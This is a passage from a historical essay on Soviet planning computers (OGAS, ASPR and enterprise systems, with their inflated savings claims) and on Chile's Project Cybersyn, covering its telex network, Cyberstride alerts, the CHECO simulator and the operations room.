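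Gosplan fared better. Safronov traces how repeated revisions turned the original network design into ASPR, Gosplan's own system of plan calculations. Santos Junior dates Gosplan's computing centre to October 1959 and says it employed about 1,200 people, but finds that Gosplan used only part of what the centre calculated. According to L. S. Grebnev's study of Gosplan in the 1970s and 1980s, the centre was Gosplan's largest unit and outlived it, becoming a centre for economic analysis under the Russian government.

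### Why there was no single network

Historians broadly agree on these events but disagree about their cause. Gerovitch argues that the cause was power, and the abstract of his 2008 article, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, stresses the political side of proposals that looked technical. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the cyberneticians tried to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". Officials whose authority depended on controlling information would not accept a machine that gave it to everyone, and they could usually change the machine.

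There is good evidence for this. Starovsky resisted a system that would have opened up his agency's figures, and Holland heard of similar fears among government officials well before the Politburo met. Two separate bodies cut the economic models, which would have affected who made decisions, but kept the network, which could have been built without affecting that. But the top leaders did not act as if they felt threatened. Kosygin ordered the project, Suslov openly doubted whether he was right to reject it, and the Party kept the name in use for a decade. The resistance came mostly from agencies at the level below, which had something specific to lose to a specific rival.

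Peters blames the failure of OGAS on "entrenched bureaucratic corruption and conflicts of interest". He argues that self-interested Soviet institutions competed without regulation, while state money and cooperation among researchers produced ARPANET, the reverse of what the two countries' economic systems would suggest. Events from 1964 to 1970 fit this account very well. The Central Statistical Administration opposed the network until it was put in charge of it, Gosplan's supporters wanted the project for Gosplan, and the finance minister fought a body that he would not control. The documents contain much less evidence of corruption than of conflicts of interest. Peters also describes the Soviet administration as a "heterarchy", something between a market and a hierarchy. One reviewer found the term too vague to be useful, but Peters's argument hardly depends on it.

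In *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR*, Safronov puts more weight on weak machines and software than on hostile officials. He adds that experienced planners distrusted the new methods and that the developers had to make alliances with one ministry after another. The goal remained a single nationwide system through every revision. Other evidence supports him on the technology. According to the CIA study, the hardware for the network was not available in 1964–66. Glushkov himself admitted in 1982 that nobody had yet assembled a team good enough to build the distributed data banks OGAS depended on, and that the job needed people from the whole country.

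Weak hardware does not explain the decision of October 1970, however. If the Politburo had mainly worried about hardware, it could have kept the state committee, started on the models, which needed mathematicians more than machines, and postponed the network until the factories could supply it. Instead it approved the part that depended most on scarce equipment and rejected the part that depended on authority. Money was not the whole difficulty either. The CIA study puts expected Soviet spending on computing in the economy between 1966 and 1985 at 24.5 billion roubles. That figure covers more kinds of computing and a slightly longer period than Glushkov's 20 billion, but the state clearly found money on that scale for computers it did not connect.

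Safronov's organisational explanation is more convincing than his technical one, and is close to Peters's. He concludes that the main obstacle was a "lack of command in the command economy". Santos Junior blames excessive centralisation, which is hard to reconcile with a centre that could not make its statisticians, planners and finance minister accept one design. Peters and Safronov still disagree, though mostly about emphasis. Peters treats the agencies' rivalry as the cause, while Safronov treats it as one limit among several. Which of them is right depends on what the network was supposed to do. The rivalry was probably enough to prevent the existing computers from being linked. Continuous planning of the whole economy would have failed in the 1970s even if every agency had cooperated, because the Soviet Union lacked the necessary machines, programs and honestly reported figures.

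A smaller episode suggests that ministries would have evaded Glushkov's orders for OGAS even if he had got them signed. Around 1970 his institute designed a standard management system at a radio factory in Kuntsevo, near Moscow, and he obtained orders that 600 systems under construction in nine ministries should follow it. Ministries that had already built their own systems put "Kuntsevo" on the paperwork and carried on as before. Only the Ministry of Machine Building adopted the design, which Glushkov said was because it had started later than the others. Most ministries had already started by the time the Politburo met.

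## What was installed in Soviet enterprises and how success was counted

While the agencies in Moscow argued over the national network, ministries and factories kept buying their own computers. The CIA's contractor estimated that spending on all types of automated management systems was 1 billion roubles in 1966–70, 3 to 5 billion in 1971–75 and 6 billion in 1976–80, and projected 11 billion for 1981–85. Soviet statisticians counted 3,672 enterprise systems by the end of 1985, which suggests that 8.4 per cent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had one.

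The true share was less than half that, because the 3,672 included systems for territorial administrations and general data-processing systems. Nakae (1988), in a Japanese research note on the computerisation of Soviet planning and management, broke the official figures down by type. Only 1,674 of the systems belonged to enterprises, so the true share was under 4 per cent.

| Period | Spending on all systems (billion roubles) | Enterprise systems introduced | Territorial and data-processing systems introduced | Process-control systems introduced |
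|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 1 | 151 | 74 | 170 |
| 1971–75 | 3–5 | 838 | 739 | 564 |
| 1976–80 | 6 | 389 | 587 | 1,306 |
| 1981–85 | 11 (projected) | 296 | 598 | 2,611 |
| Total | 21–23 | 1,674 | 1,998 | 4,651 |

Most of the growth after 1975 came from process-control systems, which regulate machinery such as furnaces or pipelines and do no planning. The target for enterprise systems in 1971–75 was 1,800. The ministries installed 838, and they never came close to that number again.

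The totals count every system introduced, regardless of what happened to it afterwards, and the contractor suspected that some were barely functioning. Nakae cites Martin Cave, a British economist who studied Soviet computing, on the first batch. Cave found that ministries slightly exceeded their target for 1966–70, mostly with isolated computers that did two or three routine jobs.

The systems went mainly to large plants, so they covered a larger part of industry than the percentages suggest. The contractor estimated that about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one. Most other enterprises relied on adding machines, abacuses and the punched-card tabulators of the Central Statistical Administration. In 1982 that agency served about 91,000 organisations and used computers to process only 13 per cent of the information they sent in.

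### What an enterprise system did

The average system of the early 1980s cost about 800,000 roubles, roughly half of it for the computer and its peripherals, and another 200,000 a year to run. It had a program for each of about 34 tasks. Clerks copied figures from paper forms onto punched cards or tape, the computer processed them in a batch, and managers received a printed report in a standard format. Foremen generally had no terminal on which to look up the day's output.

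One task was to work out how much metal to request for the coming year. For each product in the plan, the computer looked up the parts, multiplied the number of each part needed by its official metal allowance and added up the results. The arithmetic was simple, but the yearly plan at the Vladimir Ilyich electromechanical factory in Moscow ran to more than 8,000 documents with about 4 million figures. A planning department could spend six months on such a plan. If the ministry then changed the targets, as it often did, recalculating by hand took another three or four months. Few factories tried to do this by hand, but a computer made it feasible.

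That was a real gain, and so was replacing some of the clerks who added up wages and stocks. The centralised accounting centres also kept the books for many farms and small enterprises that could never have had their own computer. These jobs suited the available machines because bookkeeping follows fixed rules, and the factory had to send the reports to its ministry, the Finance Ministry and the statisticians anyway.

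According to the CIA study, accounting made up 40 to 50 per cent of the calculations in enterprise systems in the 1970s, and planning made up most of the rest. A 1984 survey of Lithuanian enterprises classed more than 70 per cent of tasks as "regulation", which the contractor took to mean accounting. In Nakae's figures for the early 1980s, bookkeeping was only about 12 per cent of tasks and day-to-day production control was 22 per cent, but much of this production control was also record-keeping of how many parts the shop had finished, how many were still in progress, and how much of its plan the factory had completed.

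Designers had hoped for more ambitious systems that would find the best plan for a factory using the kind of method Kantorovich had invented. A few enterprises succeeded in this. The Barnaul Radio Factory in Siberia reported 7 per cent more output from optimal planning. The Ministry of the Fish Industry let trawler captains choose their own trip plans with the computer's help, and the plans they chose were 3 to 4 per cent better than the traditional ones but 7 to 8 per cent worse than the computer's best. The ministry's designers accepted the shortfall, which probably explains why captains used the system.

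More often the best plan was useless because the factory was not free to carry it out. Oil enterprises calculated optimal plans that bore no relation to the targets set from above, and their workers followed the targets because meeting them earned the bonus. At the television plant in Lvov, designers installed a production monitoring system that assumed deliveries would be timed to the minute. Suppliers timed them only to within three or four months, and the plant lost almost as much working time as before. Researchers built 22 models for the construction industry, but builders were using only two of them a decade later.

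The contractor also describes an attempt to save scarce metal by using less of it in pipes. The pipe makers' economic results got worse, Gosplan found the plan unacceptable, and customers did not get the assortment of pipes they needed. A Soviet participant concluded that only the institute that had proposed the method gained from it.

### Why a manager might prefer the abacus

To install a system, an enterprise had to change its forms, retrain staff and run the old and new procedures side by side for a while, with no reduction in its output target. The most widely used mainframes still broke down about once a week. If the factory missed its plan during the changeover, the manager and the workers lost their bonuses. If the system eventually raised output, the ministry could raise the next year's target. A sensible manager would therefore wait for others to go first.

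Accurate records were also a problem for Soviet managers, who padded their requests for materials, paid idle workers when supplies failed to arrive, and sometimes counted next month's output toward this month's plan. Paper records hid these practices well, because nobody had time to compare the stores ledger with the wage sheets, and a manager could blame any discrepancy on a clerk's arithmetic. A computer that held all the records could compare them in minutes. The CIA's contractor wrote that automatic data collection would leave a director "naked before his critics".

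This helps to explain why the systems that factories accepted were modest. Each department's programs had their own files, and the printouts were mostly lists of quantities that copied the old paper reports. Managers saved on clerks without exposing themselves to closer scrutiny. When officials later designed a standard accounting package that would cross-check records, the contractor expected enterprises to be slow to adopt it.

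It is harder to establish how many managers entered false figures into the computer. The contractor explains that they could, for instance, inflate the amount of material each product was supposed to need, much as the steelworks overstated its coal. Soviet authors reported large discrepancies between computer records and actual stock, and complained of "errors and exaggerations" in enterprise data. Some of these were surely typing mistakes. There is strong evidence that managers had a motive to falsify data but little evidence of specific frauds in computer systems, which is to be expected because successful fraud goes undetected.

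Reporting honestly did not necessarily help a manager either. The Barnaul factory had one of the most widely publicised systems in the country and supported its requests for materials with accurate computer reports, but the ministry still cut them. The ministry had reason to do so, because if it had accepted every computerised request, many factories would soon have padded theirs.

Open resistance left a better record, because newspapers wrote about it. JPRS's *USSR Report* (1987), a volume of Soviet articles translated by an American government service, includes one from *Pravda Ukrainy* about a tyre repair plant at Brovary, near Kiev. The plant had spent more than a million roubles on a process-control system for its vulcanisers, the machines that cure the rubber. Six years later, it had earned none of that money back. The managers blamed faulty programs. Specialists from the Kiev Institute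 for Automation told them to repair the machinery, stop slovenliness and theft, and change how the operators were paid, but the managers ignored the advice.

The director admitted to the reporter that he had never studied the practical use of computers. The reporter accused a deputy minister of caring more about showing the system at an exhibition than about training anyone to run it. By April 1986, 47 of the 60 vulcanisers were under computer control, and 12 to 15 were working on any one shift. The reporter sided with the computer staff, so the managers' complaints about the programs may deserve more weight than he gave them. But a quality inspector at the plant said that tyres made under computer control were much better than those made by hand.

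### Calculated savings

Officially, the systems were a very good investment. The fullest figures come from a survey of 1,069 enterprises, all customers of Soyuzsistemprom, the association in the Ministry of Instrument Building that installed the systems. A Soviet textbook published the results, which Nakae reproduces. The average annual gain per system rose from 303,000 roubles for those installed in 1971–75 to 600,000 for those installed in 1981–85, and the payback period fell from 1.8 years to 1.2.

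The survey was not a neutral sample, because Soyuzsistemprom's systems worked better than those that factories developed for themselves. The association had also proposed the standard method for calculating the gains. The payback period of 1.8 years does not quite fit the other figures either. The early systems cost 910,000 roubles on average, which would take three years to recover at 303,000 a year, so the 1.8 figure must have been based on a larger gain or a smaller cost.

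Nakae's main objection is that the method calculated the gain by adding up higher profits, savings to customers from better products, and savings on buildings, equipment and stocks. All of these can rise for reasons unrelated to a computer, such as a price change or a good new foreman. He would have counted only the reduction in labour and other costs in the offices where the computer did the work. That figure would be far smaller, but it would miss any benefit from better decisions, which the designers had promised.

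Developers also had a reason to forecast a quick return. Gosplan required investment in computing to earn more than the average standard for investment, which in the 1970s was 30 kopecks a year per rouble, so a system that paid for itself in four years would fall short. When researchers asked developers and users about the same kind of system in one branch of engineering, the two groups agreed on its cost, but the developers' estimate of the reduction in production costs was nearly twice the users'. The textbook attributed the gap partly to users' distrust of the claimed benefits.

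In a March 1986 article that appears in JPRS, the economist R. I. Zabotina wrote that many enterprises filled in their statistical returns with gains that did not match any actual fall in their use of labour or materials. They reported the planned effect as the actual one, so a forecast made to get a project approved was used a few years later as evidence that the project had worked.

Zabotina's institute proposed starting from actual reductions in the labour and materials that each product required. Some systems helped managers rather than machinists and so produced no such reductions. For these, she compared the enterprise's spending on management with a base year. She counted four ways to improve management (organisation, skills, equipment and methods) and credited computers with a quarter of the saving. If management costs fell by 40,000 roubles, she would credit the computer with 10,000,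 even if nobody had used it. The first half of her method was an improvement, but the second shows how little anyone knew about the effect of a computer on an office.

Some claims were even larger. Nikolai Fedorenko, head of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, said that optimisation models cut unit costs by 5 to 7 per cent. In 1983, experts drawing on a survey of 103 enterprises concluded that production control could reduce waste by 7.35 per cent, a very precise figure for a potential saving. The CIA's contractor looked for evidence that such gains had occurred and found mostly formal calculations, "at best problematical, and at worst, deliberate distortions".

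### Complaints from inside

Soviet specialists published much of this criticism, and some of it was harsher than anything the CIA published. In 1983 S. Golobokov, who worked on supply in the metals industry, wrote that under existing conditions "electronic computers will not help at all", because suppliers and railways could meet their own plans while delivering late. V. I. Danilov-Danilyan, who had supported optimal planning in the early 1970s, had decided by 1986 that automation was not the main way to improve management. Nakae reports that Danilov-Danilyan proposed dropping the word "automated" from the systems' name because they only supplied managers with information.

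JPRS's *USSR Report* (1986) translates "Appearance of Well-Being", an article by E. Khazanovich, who ran the computer centre of a regional supply administration. He estimated that supply offices across the country had automated 38.6 per cent of their bookkeeping, 17 per cent of their delivery checks and little more than 13 per cent of the work of estimating demand and allocating materials. Between 1966 and 1980 spending on automation had grown faster than automation itself. The offices had hired many data-processing workers, and their management staff had grown too. Khazanovich still thought the computers had paid for themselves, and he praised an Estonian office that had run its delivery paperwork on a computer for more than ten years.

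Nikolai Gorshkov, the head of the new State Committee for Computing and Informatics, said that the country's medium-sized mainframes ran for about 11 hours a day and did productive work for three or four of them. He added that some enterprises had bought theirs to show that they were no worse than others. Gorshkov had some interest in painting a gloomy picture, since he was making the case for his own committee. But the contractor cites another official, the academician Nikita Moiseyev, who also put their use at less than half of capacity.

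Germogen Pospelov, who chaired the scientific council on artificial intelligence, was the best-known Soviet specialist in the field to speak up. In an interview of May 1986, also in JPRS, he complained that people, including computer scientists, credited machines with human abilities when a computer only follows the program somebody has written. His example was network planning, which schedules a large project by listing every operation and what has to be finished before it can start. A manager would ask his staff for their estimates, let the computer turn them into a schedule, sign it without looking, and blame the computer when the work fell behind.

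Pospelov thought this was mostly an honest mistake. He believed managers overrated the machine and gave it a responsibility that belonged to them, since only they knew which of their people were reliable and what was likely to go wrong. He wanted systems in which a person works with the machine and corrects it. He made the same point about missile defence, where a wrong decision might be impossible to undo.

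A 1966 government resolution ordered ministries to adopt network planning, and Kushnirsky's team drew up a network of more than 5,000 operations for producing Ukraine's economic plan. The planners gradually fell behind the schedule until it was useless. Kushnirsky received a certificate confirming that he had introduced the model and that the experiment was a success, but the Ukrainian planners never used network planning again.

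### ASPR, Gosplan's own system

A factory could blame its ministry when a computer system failed, but Gosplan had no ministry above it to cut its requests. It also had imported machines and the largest planning staff in the country, so computerised planning should have had its best chance in Gosplan's own system, ASPR. A former employee of Gosplan's computing centre has written that from 1975 the centre calculated all state plans entirely by computer.

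The 1975 claim is hard to reconcile with the records of the time. According to Nakae, Gosplan had put about 1,100 tasks on the computer by the end of ASPR's first phase, which ran from 1972 to 1977. This was a tenth of the number it had intended, and about four-fifths of the tasks were data processing. The claim may be true of the final tables, which the centre could have added up and printed, but it cannot be true of the planning as a whole.

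Kushnirsky cites an article in which the head of the ASPR office put direct calculation, the ordinary arithmetic of totals and allowances, at 90 per cent of the computer work on annual plans. Optimisation was to handle 35 per cent of the calculations for five-year plans and 43 per cent for longer ones, though Kushnirsky doubted that these figures were exact. Gosplan's chief designer, N. P. Lebedinsky, admitted that his teams had solved their problems separately and had no common database, and that staff still had to carry some information by hand between computers.

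The designers dealt with deadlines by calling everything they had finished the "first list" of problems. Nobody had set the number of lists, so they could keep revising the first one for as long as the funding lasted. Kushnirsky reviewed some of the documents in 1976–78 and found them too poor for a programmer to use. At a conference in 1973 he had suggested starting with a small core of national indicators that everybody else could fit their work to. A leading designer told him there was no need for "inventions". In 1980 Gosplan officially started such a core, and its teams had to rework many of the problems they had already solved.

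Planners had never expected the machines to choose the plan. Kushnirsky says they wanted data banks and faster processing, which they got to some extent. The core of the system was in wide use by 1984–85, when Gosplan was drafting the next five-year plan. The number of tasks at the national level rose from about 2,900 in 1980 to 4,000 in 1982. The planning committee of the Russian republic used computer calculations for about 60 per cent of the documents in its draft annual plan. It described its summary five-year plan as completely automated. Computers printed 6,600 pages of that plan, but the use of mathematical models was still a task for the future.

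Cave, whom Nakae quotes, concluded that Soviet management computers had succeeded only locally, that nobody had properly joined the systems together, and that they had not raised planning to a new level even inside a single organisation. This is probably the fairest summary of ASPR as well. Nakae is a little kinder, because he considers routine data processing worthwhile in itself and thinks it is a mistake to judge the systems only by how many optimisation problems they solved.

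Why ASPR went no further is still disputed. *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* gives a technical and organisational explanation. *The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPC)* (2022) instead argues that Gosplan's theory sent the project the wrong way from the start, and that a better theory might have succeeded on the same computers. Nobody can test that now. Kushnirsky's explanation is simpler and fits the evidence better. Gosplan would pay only for methods it already approved, so the institutes wrote programs for the planning it already did, and a better theory would have needed someone willing to fund it.

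The Ukrainian planning committee had one of the more advanced versions. Its computing director, M. Matveyev, and his colleague S. Kamenetsky gave a candid account of it in December 1985, available in JPRS. The computers ran nearly 3,000 tasks and prepared more than 70 per cent of the forms in the draft plan. But planners still had to supply most of the data themselves, which added to their routine work, and departments still reconciled their sections of the plan by hand. Matveyev and Kamenetsky reported a return on the system of almost twice the official norm. They conceded that the efficiency of the far larger system they wanted next was hard to measure precisely, but forecast that it would pay for itself in about a year.

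## Project Cybersyn: its design and its timetable

Gosplan began the first phase of ASPR in 1972. In March of that year, 35 people in Chile were building a system to supervise the newly nationalised industries, using time on a single computer. Stafford Beer had promised that by then the system would be starting to help the government make decisions.

### Fernando Flores's letter

*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) traces Beer's connection with Chile to the 1960s, when his consulting firm, SIGMA, advised the Chilean steel industry and railways. SIGMA hired students to help, including Fernando Flores, who read Beer's books and later taught at the Catholic University in Santiago. Flores's membership of a small party in Allende's coalition helped bring him to CORFO. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization"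 on a national scale.

Beer had left his philosophy studies for the army and never took a degree. He was a manager in the British steel industry when a friend gave him Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, and he had been applying cybernetics to companies ever since. He replied to Flores within three weeks, offering to give up any of his existing contracts to take part in the work. They met in August at Beer's London club. Flores spoke little English and Beer spoke no Spanish, so they talked in a mixture of French, English and Latin.

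Beer landed in Santiago on 4 November. By his account in *Brain of the Firm*, he and Flores's group then worked to exhaustion for eight days, and everyone read the book's manuscript to gain a shared vocabulary. An economics undersecretary explained that the price of copper had fallen and the country would run out of foreign reserves within a year. Beer thought it pointless to offer a year-long study to a manager who had to decide by the end of the month. He therefore set a deadline four months away, which shocked some of the younger scientists. He based it on how long the government could wait, before anyone had estimated how long the programming would take.

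On the evening of 12 November Beer explained the plan to Allende, with only a translator present. Allende had trained as a pathologist, so Beer drew the system on paper as a nervous system. Allende wanted to be sure it would decentralise control, involve the workers and reduce bureaucracy. When Beer drew the top box, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" ("the people"). The story comes mainly from Beer, although Medina also interviewed the translator. Allende told Beer to go ahead quickly.

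### Variety and autonomy

Beer's management cybernetics starts from variety, the number of different states a system can be in. A workshop with ten machines, each either running or stopped, has 1,024 possible states, and one with twenty machines has more than a million. A minister responsible for several hundred enterprises therefore cannot have an answer ready for every state they might be in.

The British cybernetician Ross Ashby had formulated a law that a controller needs as much variety as the system it controls. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on and off can warm a cold room but cannot cool a hot one. A government that lacks enough responses can hire more officials, or it can let the people on the spot deal with most problems and hear only about the rest. Beer preferred the second course, so he saw factory autonomy as a practical necessity as well as a political ideal. Hayek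 had also started from the limits of what a centre can know, but he concluded that the economy needed market prices.

Beer set out the arrangement in his "viable system model", which has five levels. In a Chilean enterprise they would have been as follows:

1. The individual plants, which run themselves within limits.
2. A channel that carries their figures to one another and up to the next level, which Beer compared to the spinal cord.
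3. The director of operations, who keeps the plants working together.
4. A planning department that looks outwards and ahead, which most Chilean state enterprises did not have.
5. The chief executive, who sets the overall direction.

The top two levels would step in only when the lower three could not solve a serious problem. Beer believed that the same five levels recur at every scale, so an enterprise is a bottom-level unit of its industrial sector, and the sector is a bottom-level unit of national industry. In principle, the team could therefore use one design from the factory floor to the presidential palace.

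This suited a government that wanted socialism without a Chilean Gosplan. Allende had promised to preserve elections and civil liberties and to bring workers into management. He also told the French writer Régis Debray that his side "always shall be in favour of a centralised economy" and that companies would have to conform to the government's planning. Beer's model contains the same tension, because top management can sacrifice the interests of one division to those of the others. Medina regards this resemblance as a large part of the project's appeal. The model also left open the hardest political question, which was when the whole should come first. It provides for someone to decide this but gives no rule for deciding it.

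### One computer and a network of telex machines

Beer told the team that even the richest countries received their economic figures about nine months late on average. Their governments were therefore trying to correct problems that had already changed. Beer wanted Chile to regulate its industry in "real time".

The equipment for this was scarce. In 1968 three American companies had fewer than 50 computers installed in Chile. The national computer agency, ECOM, owned four large machines and could spare time on only one. Beer says he would have liked a small computer in every factory, but Chile had none and could not afford them. The team instead proposed to connect the factories to the computer by telex, which sends typed messages between machines over telecommunication lines. Chile had a microwave network that it had used to track satellites, and the state telecommunications company had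 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed.

The team called this network Cybernet. Some factory managers agreed to cooperate because they would get a free telex machine, and several private owners asked to join for the same reason. Each firm could send its figures only once a day, so "real time" meant daily in practice, and staff had to keep reminding managers to send them. The first computer, an IBM 360/50, was in such demand that results took more than 48 hours, so the team moved the work to a less busy Burroughs 3500.

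### Three ratios for every process

Engineers visited the factories and drew a flow chart of each one, with boxes and lines sized in proportion to the quantities passing through them. They chose a few things to measure, such as stocks of raw material or the output of a process that might hold up the rest. Medina puts the number at about five for each plant and Beer at ten or a dozen. Beer also wanted to measure social unease, and the nearest he could get was absenteeism, calculated from the number of employees on the payroll and the number who turned up.

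For each measure, the computer compared three figures. Suppose a plant made 60 tonnes yesterday. With its existing machines and workers it could have made 80, which Beer called its capability. With investment it could make 100, which he called its potentiality.

| Index | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Actual output ÷ capability = 60 ÷ 80 | 0.75 |
| Latency | Capability ÷ potentiality = 80 ÷ 100 | 0.8 |
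| Performance | Productivity × latency = 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.6 |

Performance is also 60 divided by 100. It is split into productivity and latency because plants with the same performance can need different remedies. If a second plant also makes 60 tonnes and could make 100 with investment, but is already working at full capacity, its productivity is 1 and its latency 0.6. Better management could raise the first plant's output by a third, but the second needs new machines to produce more.

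Because the indices are ratios, an official can read them for cement as easily as for cloth, and one program can process them all. But the ratios don't show a plant's size, so a productivity of 0.75 looks the same at a small button factory and at the country's largest steelworks. Averaging them can also hide a problem at one plant, since 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6. Beer recognised that the higher levels needed their own indices, built from the plants' figures, and admitted that the team's solution was rough and ready.

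The daily output figure was useful only if the capability and potentiality it was compared with were accurate, and the engineers agreed those two values with each factory's management, usually a workers' committee. A factory that persuaded them that its capability was 65 tonnes instead of 80 would score 0.92 for productivity without making anything more. Its performance would stay at 0.6, so an alert official could still notice, unless the factory had also understated its potentiality. Soviet managers had hidden capacity in this way for decades. Cosma Shalizi points out in his notes on Medina's book that the book does not discuss false reporting, and suggests that the possibility may not have occurred to anyone on the project.

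### Deciding when to raise an alert

The second component, a set of programs called Cyberstride, had to distinguish ordinary day-to-day variation in a factory's output from the start of a real decline. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability as new evidence arrives.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a plant's output has really dropped. Suppose also that a real drop produces a low reading 80 per cent of the time and ordinary variation produces one 4 per cent of the time, so a low reading is 20 times more likely if output has dropped. Among 1,000 such cases, the 50 real drops give 40 low readings and the other 950 cases give 38. The probability of a real drop after one low reading is therefore 40 out of 78, or about 51 per cent.

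If the next day's reading is also low, 32 of the 40 real drops remain, but only one or two of the 38 others, so the probability of a real drop rises to about 95 per cent. If the second reading is normal, the probability falls to about 18 per cent.

When to alert somebody is a separate choice. Beer expected the program to examine tens of thousands of indices a day. With 10,000 indices and the same odds, alerting people after a single low reading would produce about 380 false alarms a day, which would overwhelm the managers. Waiting for a second low reading would cut the false alarms to about 15 but delay each alert by a day. The example also assumes that one day's chance variation is independent of the next day's. But a broken weighing machine gives a low reading every morning, so the program would soon be almost certain of a drop that had not happened.

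The Cyberstride program distinguished several kinds of change in an index. If an index read 0.75, then 0.60, then 0.75 again, something odd had happened for a day. If it fell to 0.60 and stayed there, output had moved to a lower level. If it read 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69, it was sliding, and the program could forecast its value a few days ahead. Cyberstride kept a probability for each explanation and became more sensitive when it detected signs of change.

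The method was new. Beer had hired the London office of the consultants Arthur Andersen to write the first version, and they had just settled on the mathematics when their project manager, Alan Dunsmuir, telephoned him about an article by P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens in the *Operational Research Quarterly* of December 1971. Beer read it overnight, and the next day they dropped the method they had agreed and adopted the new one, although nobody knew how it would perform. They then found they had to adjust it separately for every series of figures. In May 1972, with computer time short, adjusting it for eight series took a week, so a factory with ten indices would have taken longer. The team later wrote programs to do the adjusting.

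### Passing a problem upwards

Under Beer's plan, an alert would first go only to the factory concerned. The engineers and the factory would agree in advance how long each kind of problem should take to fix. A shortage of thread might get two days and a broken loom ten. If the index had not recovered by then, the alert would automatically go to the next level up as what Beer called an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. From the enterprise it could go to the committee for the sector, then to one of four branches of industry, and finally to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a factory's problem reached the minister, since everybody below would have failed.

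Beer called the choice of these recovery times "designing freedom". If they are too short, the centre constantly interferes, and if they are too long, it learns of a crisis too late to help. Factories could also add their own measures without disclosing what they stood for, and the computer would still monitor the numbers. The program passed on only the exceptions, so officials would not have to read everything, and Beer intended it to discard the rest. However, he agreed to store the figures for the time being, to compare them with those in the government's existing plan.

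Because the system had one computer in Santiago, a factory's freedom depended on the staff there keeping its alerts private, and they did not. Isaquino Benadof, who ran the software work at ECOM, told Medina that his office sent each day's results to CORFO without notifying the factories' managers. In Medina's later book, the staff alerted the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and the project director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. On either account, factories did not get the private interval that made the scheme decentralised, and removing it required no change to the program.

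### The economic simulator

The third component, CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a program for trying out policies. Chile's planning office already used input-output tables, but Beer rejected them for this purpose. He argued that they describe an economy at one moment, handle chance poorly, and take the economy's structure as given when the government's aim was to change it.

A simulator instead calculates how quantities change from one month to the next. Suppose a country has $300 million in foreign currency, earns $80 million a month from exports and spends $100 million a month on imports. Its reserves run out after 15 months. If rising wages add another $2 million to the import bill every month, they run out in the eleventh month. When there are many such links, and some form loops, the consequences of a policy are hard to foresee without a computer. Ron Anderton, a British systems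 engineer, wrote the first version in DYNAMO, a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a Chilean team under the chemical engineer Mario Grandi checked his calculations.

Beer had asked for a tentative model by March 1972. The first runs came in June, and by September the team had an experimental model of national income, inflation and foreign exchange, with smaller ones of light industry and car making. The team members saw themselves as still learning, and nobody wanted to rely on the results. When an early version failed its tests against national statistics, they blamed the statistics for being out of date. They may have been right, but the explanation was also convenient, because it strengthened the case for the telex network and could not be checked without better figures. Beer's remedy was to feed each day's factory data into the model and rerun a ten-year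 forecast every day. The team never did this, and the simulator remained experimental.

### The operations room

The fourth component, and the best remembered, was a room in which a few people could see the state of industry and decide what to do. Beer took the idea from British war rooms. The German designer Gui Bonsiepe and his group at a state technology institute built a prototype in Santiago, a hexagon ten metres across. It had seven fibreglass chairs in a circle, an odd number so that votes could not be tied. Each chair had an ashtray on one arm and a set of large buttons on the other. Beer chose buttons because he did not expect the occupants to be able to type. He said he meant the room for workers' committees, not a government elite.

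*How to Design a Revolution* (2024), which Medina co-edited, describes how the operations room worked. The buttons controlled slide projectors behind the wall, which could show any of 1,200 pictures on three screens. Two panels listed the alerts that had travelled up the hierarchy, in green for the enterprise level, yellow for the sector and red for the branch. A person behind the wall put the alerts up by hand on strips of acrylic tape. Another wall had magnets that the occupants could move to represent parts of the economy, in place of the simulator.

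None of the screens was connected to the computer. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand and photographed it for the projectors, so a minister sitting in the room would have seen figures only as recent as the last set of slides. This was a sensible, cheap way to build a prototype, and slides were easier to read than the small television screens of the time. But photographs of the room, which usually show it empty, make the system look much more automatic than it was.

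### What worked, and when

| Part | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Within about four months of November 1971 | On time, according to Beer |
| Temporary Cyberstride | 13 March 1972 | First results on 21 March; running without problems by July |
| Permanent Cyberstride | End of August 1972 | First results on 11 November |
| CHECO | Tentative model by March 1972 | First runs in June; still experimental in September |
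| Operations room | October 1972, later November | In experimental working order on 10 January 1973 |
| Help with actual decisions | March 1972 | Not from the software by that date |

Most of these delays were short. The permanent software was about ten weeks late, and the room was finished about three months later than Beer's original date of 9 October, mainly because CORFO struggled to find a big enough building and equipment from Britain arrived late. CORFO eventually leased the former offices of *Reader's Digest*. This was very quick by the standards of Soviet computing, or of government computing generally.

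The team met the March date for the software only by changing what it would deliver. Work in London began on 10 January, and the consultants calculated that a finished program would take until 19 June. Beer insisted on having something by March, so they took shortcuts to write a temporary version alongside the permanent one. When it produced its first results, Beer sent Anderton a telex: "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." Medina, however, describes these results as a simulation of the daily routine that would follow once the permanent programs were ready. Engineers still had to study every enterprise and decide what to measure and which values were normal. Four months later the program was handling thirty indices, about enough for three factories by Beer's own figure for indices per factory.

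Beer later wrote that the team had accomplished the plan by March 1972 as intended, with the operations room as the only apparent exception. His own dates for the simulator contradict this. A trial run also could not meet his objective of helping the government make decisions. His claim makes sense only if the plan was to have the tools in some working form, a much easier target.

Allende visited the operations room on 31 December 1972, sat in a chair and pressed the buttons. The summer heat had disrupted the electronics, and the projectors showed the wrong slides. He told the team to keep going. Beer recorded that everything was in experimental working order ten days later. Medina concludes that the room never became operational, because the government did not use it to run anything. The two accounts are compatible, since a prototype can work without being put to use.

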